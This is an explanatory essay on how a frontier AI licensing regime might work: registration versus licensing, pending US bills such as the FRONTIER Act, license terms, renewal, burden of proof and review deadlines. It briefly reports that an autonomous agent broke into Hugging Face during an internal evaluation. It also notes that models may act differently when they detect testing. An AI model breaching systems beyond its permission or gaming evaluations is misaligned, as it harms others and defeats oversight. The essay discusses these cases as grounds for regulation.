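# Licensing frontier AI: renewal, lapse, suspension and unlicensed operation

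## What a frontier AI license would cover and where the law stands

A frontier AI license is permission from a public authority that a company would legally need before training or releasing one of the most capable AI models. Governments have required similar licenses for decades in nuclear power, aviation, medicines, broadcasting and banking. Frontier AI licensing is still a proposal in the United States as of early December 2026, though several bills in Congress include parts of it.

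"Frontier" refers to general-purpose models at or near the highest current capability. Nobody can measure a model's capability before it exists, so legislators mostly define the class by the amount of computation used in training, and several laws and bills set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second and doing useful work 40 percent of the time, would take about 290 days to reach that threshold. A hundred thousand would take about 29 days. Early advocates thought licensing was practicable largely because few companies can pay for that much computation and an installation of that size is hard to hide.

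### License, registration, certification and approval

A hypothetical developer has rented space in a data center, plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations, and intends to sell access to the finished model.

Under a registration rule, the developer files its name and plans with an authority and may start training the same day. The authority can fine it for a late or false filing but cannot block the training run. Under certification, an assessor, often a private one, compares the developer's security and testing with a published standard and issues a certificate if they meet it. The developer may train without the certificate unless another law requires it, although customers and insurers may insist on one. Under a licensing rule, the developer must apply for a training license and wait for the authority to grant it. If the developer starts training before then, the run itself is unlawful.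 A deployment license is likewise required before the developer makes the model available to others. Approval is the narrowest of these arrangements. It amounts to a deployment license for one version of one model, which the authority grants or refuses based on test results.

Writers and legislators use the words more loosely than that. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes a licensing system as one in which developers register with a government body that then makes them follow certain practices. The FRONTIER Act, the most developed federal bill of 2026, would license the private organizations that check developers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Developers would only register. A bill said to "license frontier AI" often has no provision making training or release unlawful without permission, so it is worth checking the text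 for one.

### Where a license can attach

The idea of licensing frontier AI entered the policy debate in 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper with 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, argued that frontier models pose an unusual regulatory problem because dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and models spread quickly. It proposed a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting requirements to show regulators what developers are doing, and some means of making developers comply. Licensing was one option for securing compliance, alongside a supervisory authority that could find and punish violations. The paper discussed licensing deployment and only "potentially" development. In the same year, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh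 Hawley proposed a framework with a licensing regime for advanced models, and Smith, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, worked out what such a regime might look like in practice.

Smith divides making a frontier model into three stages, which are assembling a computing cluster, training the model, and deploying it, and says a license could be required at any of them. In his example, based on how Microsoft and OpenAI worked together at the time, Microsoft would hold a license for the data centers where frontier models are trained. OpenAI would apply for a license to train a given model in one of those centers and, after training it, for another to offer it to customers.

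An authority can judge different things at each of the three points. At the cluster it can inspect locks, networks and staff, and learn who rents the machines, but it learns little about what they produce. The license also belongs to the owner of the building, so withdrawing it would stop every tenant, including those who have done nothing wrong. Before a training run, the authority knows the developer and the plan but cannot know what the model will be able to do. The conditions of a training license therefore have to concern the developer's conduct, such as how it guards the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief can copy) and how often it stops to test. The authority can examine a finished model only at deployment, and by then some of the harm may already have happened. In Smith's example, a rival state steals the model from a poorly secured cluster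 before anyone has applied to release it.

He also mentions a simpler design, in which the developer needs only a deployment license but has to show afterward that it trained the model safely. This spares the authority one round of applications. But by then the developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the model, and the authority can only refuse release, which it will find hard to do over a lapse in paperwork a year earlier. A developer that keeps its model for its own use would never apply.

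An incident in July 2026 showed that internal use is a gap in coverage. An autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, during an internal OpenAI evaluation. OpenAI had not released the model involved. Two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Homeland Security Department order the shutdown of covered systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. On that wording, the bill would not cover the breach that prompted it. A deployment license with the same limits would also miss internal use, so a drafter has to either license training or say expressly that running a model in-house needs permission too.

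### Licensing a company or licensing an activity

Besides the activities above, an authority can license the company itself, as bank regulators do when they grant a charter. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework that she released on October 1, 2026 and has not yet introduced as a bill, would do this. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate, while smaller ones would apply to a new federal authority. Charters would require board seats for a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. High-risk systems would need separate federal approval before release, so the framework combines a company license with a product license.

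A company license suits risks that come from how an organization behaves. It covers internal use and models the company has not announced, and it spares the authority from deciding whether each update is a new product. But it requires a definition of the companies it covers. Jayapal's framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a cloud provider or a retailer with its own model would need a charter. Enforcement is also difficult. If a bank-style charter is the only license, revoking it closes the whole business, and an authority whose only option is that drastic may not act at all. With licenses for separate activities, the authority could halt one training run and leave the company's older models in service, but there would be more applications and more arguments about where one activity ends and the next begins.

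### The case for licensing, the objections and the replies

The case for requiring permission in advance depends on the kind of harm. Liability and fines, which apply after the event, deter well when the harm is limited and the company can pay for it. They deter less when the harm could be catastrophic or the act that causes it can't be undone, as when a developer posts a model's weights on the internet.

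Supporters of licensing concede the feasibility objection more readily than any other. Smith writes that the science of AI evaluation is in its infancy, that leading developers find new capabilities in models they have already released, and that machine-learning experts work in industry and universities rather than in the federal government. He adds that a regulator would have to move fast, which agencies seldom do. The usual reply is to tie the license to things an inspector can check today, such as the security of the weights and whether the developer ran the tests it promised, and to bring in outside experts for the rest. That reply is fair, but such a license certifies only that the developer took care in making the model. It would be a mistake for the public or a court to read it as a finding that the model is safe.

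Others object to the concentration of power. Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing of models would leave powerful AI in few hands and prove counterproductive. Smith shares part of this concern, warning that complex or overbroad rules could lock in a handful of dominant companies. Supporters reply that high thresholds exempt nearly everyone and that the cost of training has already concentrated the field. This reply addresses small developers' complaints better than it addresses Howard's. Thresholds don't limit the state's power over the companies above them, so the safeguards against that power are published criteria, written reasons and a court that can overturn a refusal.

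Another concern is capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. Critics can point out that the 2023 white paper that put licensing on the agenda listed employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft among its authors, although it also states that not every author endorsed every claim. A more recent case involves the Commerce Department, which would hold most of the powers in the FRONTIER Act. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a *New York Times* report that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, for suspected chip smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department followed proper procedure. The episode does not prove capture, but it gives drafters reason to consider who inside the agency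 may speak to an applicant and what record of those conversations must be kept.

The main reply to the capture argument is that a regulator that leans toward industry may still require more of companies than they require of themselves. "Right now, the companies write their own rules," Representative Sara Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Whether this reply holds depends on the license, because a captured authority can keep a competitor out, which a company's own policy cannot do. The danger is greatest where the criteria for a license are vague, and they are vaguest when the authority has to predict how a model will behave.

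### Why approval on the medicines model fits poorly

Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined that last problem in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a drug may go on sale. They call its method approval regulation, in which the state requires a minimum of experimentation on a product and bases the license wholly or partly on the results. They argue that this method is a weak fit for frontier AI if applied simply.

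The product is hard to define. A drug is a known substance at a stated dose for a stated condition, and it stays the same after the trial. But developers keep retraining a model and giving it new tools after release, and customers build it into their own products. Anderljung and colleagues admit that their definition of a frontier model is not precise enough for regulation. The FRONTIER Act counts the computation in "any subsequent substantial modification" toward its threshold, but leaves the meaning of "substantial" to a later rulemaking. Under a licensing regime, that meaning would determine whether an update needs new permission.

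The next difficulty Carpenter and Ezell raise is deep uncertainty about harm, meaning that people cannot put sensible probabilities on the outcomes, or perhaps even list them. Drug trials avoid this by sampling. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a given side effect, a statistician can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000 (three divided by the number of patients), provided the patients resemble those who will take the drug later. No one can infer a similar bound from 3,000 clean test runs of an AI model, because malicious users search for the inputs that testers missed, and a model may act differently when it can tell it is being tested.

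This matters for the FRONTIER Act as well, although the Act requires no approval. Its benchmark for private verifiers is whether a developer's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and competent experts' estimates of its probability range from one in a million to one in a hundred. The expected loss is then between $1 million and $10 billion, so for most products the verdict depends on which expert the verifier believes.

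The risks of AI can also spread. A model can harm people who never used it, its flaws can pass to other systems built on it, and people who steal or download it can make copies that the developer cannot recall. A defective drug mostly harms the people who take it, and its maker can recall the batch. Antibiotics are a partial exception, because overuse breeds resistance that harms patients who never took them. Drug approval has handled that problem badly, which if anything supports Carpenter and Ezell's point. They also note that several actors share the work of building and running a model, whereas a drug usually has one sponsor who answers for it.

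They leave open the possibility that approval could work for AI. They expect governments to learn how to fix some of the misfit from other forms of AI regulation and from better tests. That suggests starting with registration, incident reports and mandatory testing, and adding approval only once test results reliably predict behavior in use. Much of the criticism does not apply to a training license based on security, because an inspector doesn't have to forecast anything to check whether a developer has secured its weights.

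### What the law requires in December 2026

US legislators have so far enacted only the early steps in that sequence. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted oversight based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the emerging rules, California's statute took effect in January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028. Tam also lists Connecticut, whose law covers whistleblowers and internal reporting of risks. These laws are binding, but as the two works describe them, none requires a developer to get a state's permission before training or releasing a model.

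The federal arrangements now in place are voluntary. An executive order of early June 2026 invites developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written by the sponsors of a rival legislative plan. Export controls led to the suspension of two Anthropic models that same month, but these controls are part of trade law and created no general license for training or release.

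AEI and Tam cover only the United States, and a firm statement about every other country would need a wider survey. The two largest regimes elsewhere do not require a full license. The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model passes 10^25 training operations. This is a registration duty with further obligations attached. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI come closer to a license. They require a provider whose public service could sway opinion to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. But they exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public, so they do not require a license to train a model.

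Pending federal proposals vary in how close they come to a licensing system. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who had called for licensing in 2023, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would force developers to submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release. It leaves licensing to a later stage. The text on congress.wiki calls for a plan to Congress that would recommend "certification procedures, licensing requirements, and regulatory oversight structures" based on the test results. Testing before deciding on licensing is close to the order that Carpenter and Ezell's argument favors. The SAFE AI Act, which Jacobs and two colleagues published as an outline on November 19, 2026, would require safety frameworks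 and incident reports and provide for civil penalties and an emergency power. Anthropic has privately circulated a draft bill under which outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

The proposed FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, as introduced, would sort developers into three tiers and add duties as they grow. It would measure each developer's revenue and spending together with those of its affiliates over the preceding 36 months.

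| Tier | Who belongs to it | Duties the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo an annual independent audit; register; report catastrophic risk, including from internal use |
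| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain an independent verification organization with access to unredacted records at any time |

An independent verification organization, or IVO, is a private assessor, licensed by government, that reviews how a developer manages catastrophic risk. The Act sets the threshold for that risk at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the IVOs, keep the register and write the rules. Developers who breach their duties could pay up to $1 million per violation per day. The Under Secretary could also raise the coverage thresholds by rule, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan mentions no power to lower them. That may become a problem, since Anderljung and colleagues have warned that better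 data and algorithms can produce leading models with less computation.

Under this structure, a developer does not need permission to train a model. If an IVO finds the precautions inadequate, the developer has a compliance problem but may still release the model, unless the danger is imminent enough for the Secretary of Commerce to issue an emergency order. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, welcomed the bill but asked that the government be able to press companies to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

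The bill has not moved far. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23. In September, its lead sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, hoped for a November hearing and thought a combined AI bill could be ready for a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, began to rework it. Lau and colleagues note that Obernolte had not signed on to her changes by December 1.

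The main dispute is over state law. The July text would bar states from imposing new transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting duties on developers, and so would displace the frontier AI statutes of California, New York and Illinois. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that stricter state laws would survive under Trahan's revised summary of November 19, and that she had not released the full text. The revision would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models.

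Any bill that Congress has not passed when its session ends in early January 2027 will die and must be reintroduced. The new bill would face a friendlier House but the same president. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks that, with Democrats holding 56 seats, an AI bill could get the 60 votes it would first need in the Senate. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, which he thinks would be hard to get without weakening the rules.

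## Setting the term and deciding a renewal

The frontier AI laws that US states have enacted grant no permission, so nobody has yet had to decide when such a permission ends. A licensing statute would have to specify this. The length of a license determines how often the authority reassesses a developer. It also determines whether the developer or the authority has to act for the license to continue, which matters most when the evidence about a model is unclear.

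### Four ways to end a license

The simplest license ends on a fixed date. If the developer doesn't reapply before then, its permission expires without any action by the authority. This automatic expiry protects the public when the authority is short of staff or reluctant to confront a powerful company. But if testers discover in October that a model can help design a pathogen, a license that runs until March is still valid, and the authority needs some other power to step in. The developer also has to reapply even when nothing has changed. And a company that finances a data center over ten years can't be sure it will still be allowed to train models there in the third year.

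Some licenses have no end date, and the authority reviews the holder at intervals instead. After a review it can add conditions or start to revoke the license, but if it does nothing, the license continues. Investors like the certainty, but delay favors the developer. Fixed-term licenses expire even if the authority has lost half its staff, whereas an authority that short of staff may never revoke a license with no end date.

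A trigger ends the license, or requires the developer to apply for a new one, when a specified event occurs, such as a new capability, a substantial modification of the model or a serious incident. This design follows the risk most closely, but it usually relies on the developer to notice the event. A company whose license ends when a test reveals a dangerous capability has a reason to run fewer tests. The authority can reduce this problem by prescribing the tests and their dates, so that skipping one is itself a breach. Modification is harder to define, because developers adjust their models so often that a broad definition could end licenses every week, while a narrow one might never apply. Incidents are the easiest trigger to define, because reporting laws already define them, but the harm may have happened by the time the trigger applies.

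A license can also cover a single training run. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft designs, would require a training authorization for any run above a computation threshold. The authorization would set out the details of the model, a timeline for the run, estimates of how the model's capabilities will progress, and the security measures agreed between the developer and the regulator. During the run, the regulator would monitor it and list the requirements for lawful deployment, and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one. The developer would perform the experiments after training. If the results met the requirements, the regulator would issue a deployment card with the conditions of release and instructions for keeping the model safe in use.

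A training authorization needs no renewal, because it ends when the run does. *Certified Safe* recommends that developers estimate capability at checkpoints during training to learn how predictable progress is. A drafter could go further and make the authorization require a halt if the model exceeds its estimated capability by a stated margin.

It is hard to define a single run, because developers train a model in stages and may keep refining it for months after the longest stage is over. The statute therefore has to say whether each stage needs its own authorization. A run license also doesn't govern the finished model, which may stay in service for years. A 2024 model bill from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, would have a new federal agency sort AI systems by level of concern and require permits to train and to deploy the more dangerous ones. A permit to deploy has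 no natural end, so its term has to come from one of the other three designs.

A license could also combine these designs by running for a fixed term but ending early if a triggering event occurs. If nobody reported the event, the license would still end on the fixed date.

### How long licenses last in other industries

US power reactors have the longest fixed terms. The Atomic Energy Act caps a reactor's first license at 40 years. Each renewal can add up to 20 more, and operators may renew any number of times, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2023). Lawmakers chose the 40-year figure for "antitrust and financial reasons", not engineering ones, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explanation quoted in Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

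In July 2026, the NRC proposed raising the maximum length of a renewal from 20 to 40 years, citing its inspectors' finding that operators were detecting and fixing aging problems in good time. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change could ultimately allow reactors to run for 100 years, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*. The society's later report, *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026), gave December as the expected date for the final rule, though Nieh had told reporters that it might slip into early 2027. The 20-year limit applies until then.

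The same NRC proposal would change early site permits, which settle most questions about a location before a company decides to build a reactor there. These permits now last at most 20 years. The NRC would remove the end date because, it argues, holders must renew whether or not anything at the site has changed. But findings that can become outdated, such as those on earthquakes or the size of the nearby population, would bind the agency for only 20 years unless the holder updated them. An AI license could work the same way on a shorter timescale, staying valid indefinitely as long as the capability tests supporting it were no more than six months old.

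British nuclear site licenses have no end date either. One license can cover a site from construction through decades of operation to the end of the clean-up, because radioactive material stays dangerous after a plant stops earning money and someone has to remain legally responsible for it. Every license requires the operator to review its safety case, the written argument that the plant is safe, and operators do a full review about every ten years. A developer that has stopped selling a model still holds its weights, so the same reasoning applies at least to security duties, which ought to outlast the permission to train or deploy.

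Under the European Union's 2004 medicines regulation, a new drug's first authorization lasts five years. The company applies for renewal at least nine months before the end, and the European Medicines Agency weighs the drug's benefits and risks again. Once renewed, the authorization normally has no end date, although regulators can require one more five-year period if safety monitoring gives them cause. Rare side effects appear only after many patients have taken a drug, so the fixed term covers the years when regulators know least. Drugs that the EU authorizes early, on incomplete data, are authorized for one year at a time. In 2023 the European Commission proposed making most authorizations unlimited from the start, which would leave fixed terms for the uncertain cases.

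US laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens or toxins, which the law calls select agents, need a certificate of registration that lasts at most three years. Holding the material without one is a crime, so the certificate is a license in the sense used here. Each worker with access also needs a security clearance, which regulators shortened from five years to three in 2012. A laboratory's safety depends heavily on who works there and what it stores, and both can change within months. Of the five regimes, this one most resembles a training license based on the security of model weights, which also depends on staff and access.

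The EU AI Act's certificates are the only ones of the five written for AI. Article 44 limits them to five years for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, and to four years for systems in listed sensitive uses, such as biometric identification. Providers can renew a certificate for the same length of time after a new assessment. The article gives no reason for either limit, though five years matches the limit for medical device certificates. The assessor can suspend or withdraw a certificate early if the system no longer meets the requirements. Certificates apply to high-risk systems, not general-purpose models, so they do not set a term for frontier models themselves.

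New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI, requires a recurring filing that looks like a renewal. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must register with a new state office, DIGIT, by January 1, 2027. They must then file a disclosure statement at least every other year, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, and after a change of ownership, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). The Act therefore combines a schedule with a trigger, but the trigger is unrelated to what the company's models can do.

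A developer that misses the two-year date violates the Act but cannot lose a license, because the Act does not issue one. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also reports that the state may take action against companies that fail to register, and that a spokesperson would not say how. A company with billions in revenue could easily pay those penalties and skip the paperwork for two years.

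### How far capability can move within one term

Frontier models improve over months, whereas reactor vessels age over decades. One measure of this improvement is the task horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, devised the measure and estimated in 2025 that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months.

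If the horizon doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) over a term of T months. With a four-month doubling time, a one-year term contains three doublings, so the horizon grows 8-fold. A two-year term contains six, so it grows 64-fold. With a seven-month doubling time, one year contains about 1.7 doublings and two years about 3.4.

| Length of term | Growth if horizons double every 4 months | Growth if horizons double every 7 months | Where a period of this length applies |
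|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8-fold | 3.3-fold | EU medicines authorized early on incomplete data |
| 2 years | 64-fold | 11-fold | Disclosure statements under New York's RAISE Act |
| 3 years | 512-fold | 35-fold | US select-agent laboratories |
| 4 years | 4,096-fold | 116-fold | EU AI Act certificates for listed sensitive uses |
| 5 years | 32,768-fold | 380-fold | First authorization of an EU medicine; EU AI Act certificates for AI in regulated products |

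If the best models can do one-hour tasks when a developer receives its license, then at the faster rate they would be able to do tasks that take a full working day by the end of a one-year license, and more than a week and a half of full-time work by the end of a two-year license. To limit growth within one term to 4-fold, or two doublings, a drafter would set the term at eight months for the faster rate or 14 months for the slower one.

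The figures for four and five years are too uncertain to treat as forecasts. The trend depends on spending on chips and electricity, which cannot keep multiplying forever, and on research that may get harder. It could also speed up if AI systems take over more of that research. The newest models provide the fewest data points and are the hardest to test, because a task that takes a person several weeks is expensive to write and check.

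An 8-fold rise in the horizon shows how different a developer's newest model may be from the one the authority had in mind when it granted the license. It does not mean that a catastrophe is eight times as likely. The horizon is measured mostly on software tasks with clear success criteria, at a 50 percent success rate, whereas the danger may depend on one particular skill, such as troubleshooting a failed laboratory procedure, which a model could acquire early or late. The danger also depends on the safeguards around the model and on who can use it.

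That difference affects some licenses more than others. A company license or a long training license lets the holder build new models during the term, so all of that growth can happen under one license. A deployment license for a model with fixed weights is affected less. The model doesn't improve on its own, though customers may connect it to better tools and attackers may find new ways around its safeguards. The risk it adds may even fall once stronger models are available to everyone. It therefore makes sense to give the fixed model a longer term and to limit the developer's permission to train new models to a year or less, at least until the authority has seen how quickly its findings go out of date.

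### What the developer files and who has to prove it

At renewal, the authority needs to know what has changed. A useful application would list new models and modifications, incidents, changes of ownership and of senior security staff, and the results of capability tests run with current methods. The authority should already have most of the other information it needs. Under the RAISE Act, large developers must send DIGIT summaries of their internal catastrophic-risk assessments every quarter and review their safety frameworks at least once a year, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). By the time a two-year statement fell due, the office would have eight of those summaries and any incident reports.

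*Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's July 2026 proposal, would drop several items from renewal applications because they repeat information the agency already holds or contain information its reviewers hardly ever need. One is a section on changes to a plant's technical specifications, since renewals very rarely require such changes. An AI authority could avoid a similar buildup of unnecessary requirements by asking only for new information and a signed statement that earlier filings are still accurate. A false statement would then be a violation that the authority could prove without any theory of AI risk.

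When safety evidence is ambiguous, the renewal decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a developer tests whether its model would help a novice make a biological weapon. The model helps more than a search engine on some steps, and experts disagree about whether the difference is enough to matter. If the developer has to show that the model is acceptably safe, the authority refuses the renewal, but if the authority has to show that the model is dangerous, the license continues. Ambiguous results like these are likely to be common with frontier models.

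In formal hearings, the US Administrative Procedure Act places the burden of proof on whoever is asking for the order, unless another statute provides otherwise. A developer seeking renewal therefore has to make the case for it, and an agency seeking to revoke a license has to make the case for revocation. A fixed term puts the burden on the developer at each renewal, whereas a license with no end date continues unless the agency can justify ending it.

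Supporters of fixed terms can argue that the developer should bear the burden of proof because it knows its model best and can afford to test it. Critics can object that nobody can prove a general-purpose model safe, so the authority could refuse renewal whenever it wished. A drafter can meet this objection by requiring the developer to prove only facts about its own conduct, which an inspector can check. If the developer does so and the authority still wants to refuse renewal because it believes the model is too dangerous, the authority should have to produce evidence and give reasons.

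### Whether a clean record earns a renewal

US broadcasting law rewards past compliance most strongly. Radio and television licenses last up to eight years. Under 47 U.S.C. 309(k), the Federal Communications Commission must renew a station's license if, over the previous term, the station served the public interest, the licensee committed no serious violations, and any lesser violations did not add up to a pattern of abuse. If the station does not meet this standard, the commission can still renew the license on conditions or for a shorter term. It may refuse renewal only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and only if no mitigating factors justify a lighter penalty. It may not consider whether someone else would use the frequency better.

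Congress added these rules in 1996. Until then, a rival could apply for a station's frequency at renewal time, and the commission had to compare the two in proceedings that could last for years. Stations had invested in transmitters and audiences, and a challenger could exploit the threat of a hearing. AI developers would be at least as exposed, since a competitor with good connections could use a renewal to delay a model that was beating its own. The ban on comparing an applicant with its rivals would be worth copying for that reason alone.

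The rest of the presumption transfers less well. A station's record is good evidence for renewal because its next eight years will probably resemble its last eight. Similarly, a developer that guarded its weights and reported incidents promptly for two years will probably keep doing so, and the authority can reasonably presume that it will. But this record is poor evidence about a new model, because even a careful company can train one with capabilities that nobody has seen before. The presumption should therefore cover only the conditions on conduct, and each new model should still go through its tests, however well the previous ones behaved.

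A presumption of renewal also strengthens the developer's legal position. If the statute says that the authority "shall" renew when certain conditions hold, the developer can claim that it is entitled to renewal and that the Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a fair procedure before the authority refuses. The claim is weaker if renewal is at the authority's discretion. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study of how to restrict dangerous AI, regard the due process risk to a licensing scheme as negligible, but they advise regulators to define what entitlement a developer has and when it begins. One sentence in the statute could do this for renewals, and without it a court would have to decide the matter in the first contested case.

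Any AI licensing statute should allow renewals shorter than the full term. An authority that can only grant a full term or refuse will hardly ever refuse. If it can renew for three months, it can respond to a late incident report or a weak test without overreacting. It could also grant a short renewal when it is still investigating the developer on the renewal date.

### Full or limited review

A renewal review can be narrow, as it is for nuclear reactors. The NRC assumes that routine inspection has kept the plant in line with its existing rules, and it concentrates on what inspection might miss, which is the slow deterioration of equipment that has to last longer than first planned. It writes that renewal is "meant to maintain a plant's current licensing basis (not change it)", and it does not reconsider whether the plant should have received its license. The operator identifies the parts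 that matter for safety and shows how it will manage their aging. A separate review covers environmental effects.

The commission has also issued a rule that would end the automatic referral of renewal applications to its independent committee of safety experts from February 2027, unless it receives significant adverse comments by December 17, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). Combined with the longer terms, this would mean that fewer outside experts review each plant, and less often. The NRC can defend that because it has decades of operating data, year-round inspectors at the plants, and the power to impose new requirements mid-term. A new AI authority would have no comparable data and might have no inspectors.

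An AI license becomes outdated mostly because people learn more about the model. The weights of a released model stay the same, but users discover what it can do, researchers publish new ways around its safeguards, and testers learn that last year's test missed something. The original finding may turn out to be the weakest part of the file, and a limited review like those used in nuclear licensing would not reexamine it.

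The authority could sensibly decide how much to recheck by how fast each finding goes out of date. It could accept the description of the company and its buildings unless something had changed. On security, it could ask what had changed since the last inspection and check a sample. It should run capability tests afresh, with the best methods available at the time, even on a model that has not changed. This costs more than the nuclear approach, but it puts the effort where the old findings are least reliable.

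### Deadlines and silence

The authority has to finish its review before the license runs out, however it divides the work. The NRC aims to complete a renewal review within one year, and in 2026 it met that target for the Hatch and Robinson plants, according to the American Nuclear Society. An agency official said the schedule depends on "a high-quality application". The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that if opponents demand a hearing, new procedures put renewals on a track that usually takes 12 months.

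A year-long review takes up 5 percent of a 20-year renewal, and the same share of a one-year AI license is 18 days. If an AI authority took as long as the NRC does, the holder of a one-year license would have to apply for renewal on the day the license was issued, when reviewers would have no record to look at. A run license could end even sooner, since a large cluster can finish a run at the usual threshold in about a month. Mark and Scher see the same mismatch in rulemaking, and they count administrative procedure among the largest obstacles to an approval system for AI. Short terms work only if the review is short, which is another reason to collect information throughout the term and ask for little at the end.

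The statute also has to specify whether an application is approved by default when the authority misses its deadline. US drug law has tried both options. Under the 1938 statute, the FDA had 60 days to object to a new drug, and if it didn't, the company could start selling. In 1960 and 1961, Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer who had doubts about thalidomide, kept it off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mainly in other countries. In 1962 Congress gave the agency 180 days and prohibited the sale of a new drug until the agency had approved it.

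In less dangerous trades, an application can still be approved automatically if the authority does not answer in time. The EU's Services Directive makes this the normal rule for businesses that need a permit to offer ordinary services, with exceptions where the public interest justifies them. The rule puts pressure on slow officials, and little harm is done if an unsuitable business is approved, because the authority can deal with it later. For frontier AI, the same rule would approve the most complicated applications by default, because an overloaded agency is least likely to finish those in time, and a developer could improve its chances by submitting more paperwork.

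If an authority can refuse an application by not answering it, it can shut down a company without explaining itself, and the company has no stated reasons to challenge. A better rule would treat a missed deadline as a refusal that the developer can immediately challenge in court and the authority must defend there. The model would stay unlicensed in the meantime, but the authority would gain nothing by stalling. The law should also limit how often the authority can pause the deadline by declaring an application incomplete. Kelsey's use of this tactic saved lives, but another official could use it to delay an application indefinitely.

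### What the First Amendment may require

In the United States, the Constitution may require a deadline. Maryland convicted Ronald Freedman, who ran a theater in Baltimore, of showing a film without first submitting it to the state's board of censors. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). It held that a state that requires permission before speech must decide within a short, specified period, ensure a prompt decision by a court, and bear the burden of proving that the law does not protect the film. The Court was concerned that a censor could otherwise block a film by delaying indefinitely.

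This applies to AI only if training or releasing a model is speech, which the Supreme Court has never decided. Mark and Scher think courts will probably protect the algorithms that engineers write, read and discuss, and the text that people produce with a model's help. They think weights are probably not protected, because weights instruct a machine and no human reads them as an expression of ideas. In their view, a license for releasing a model or giving customers access to it would still be an administrative prior restraint, which courts allow if the law sets clear standards, requires a prompt decision, provides for court review and makes the government justify a refusal.

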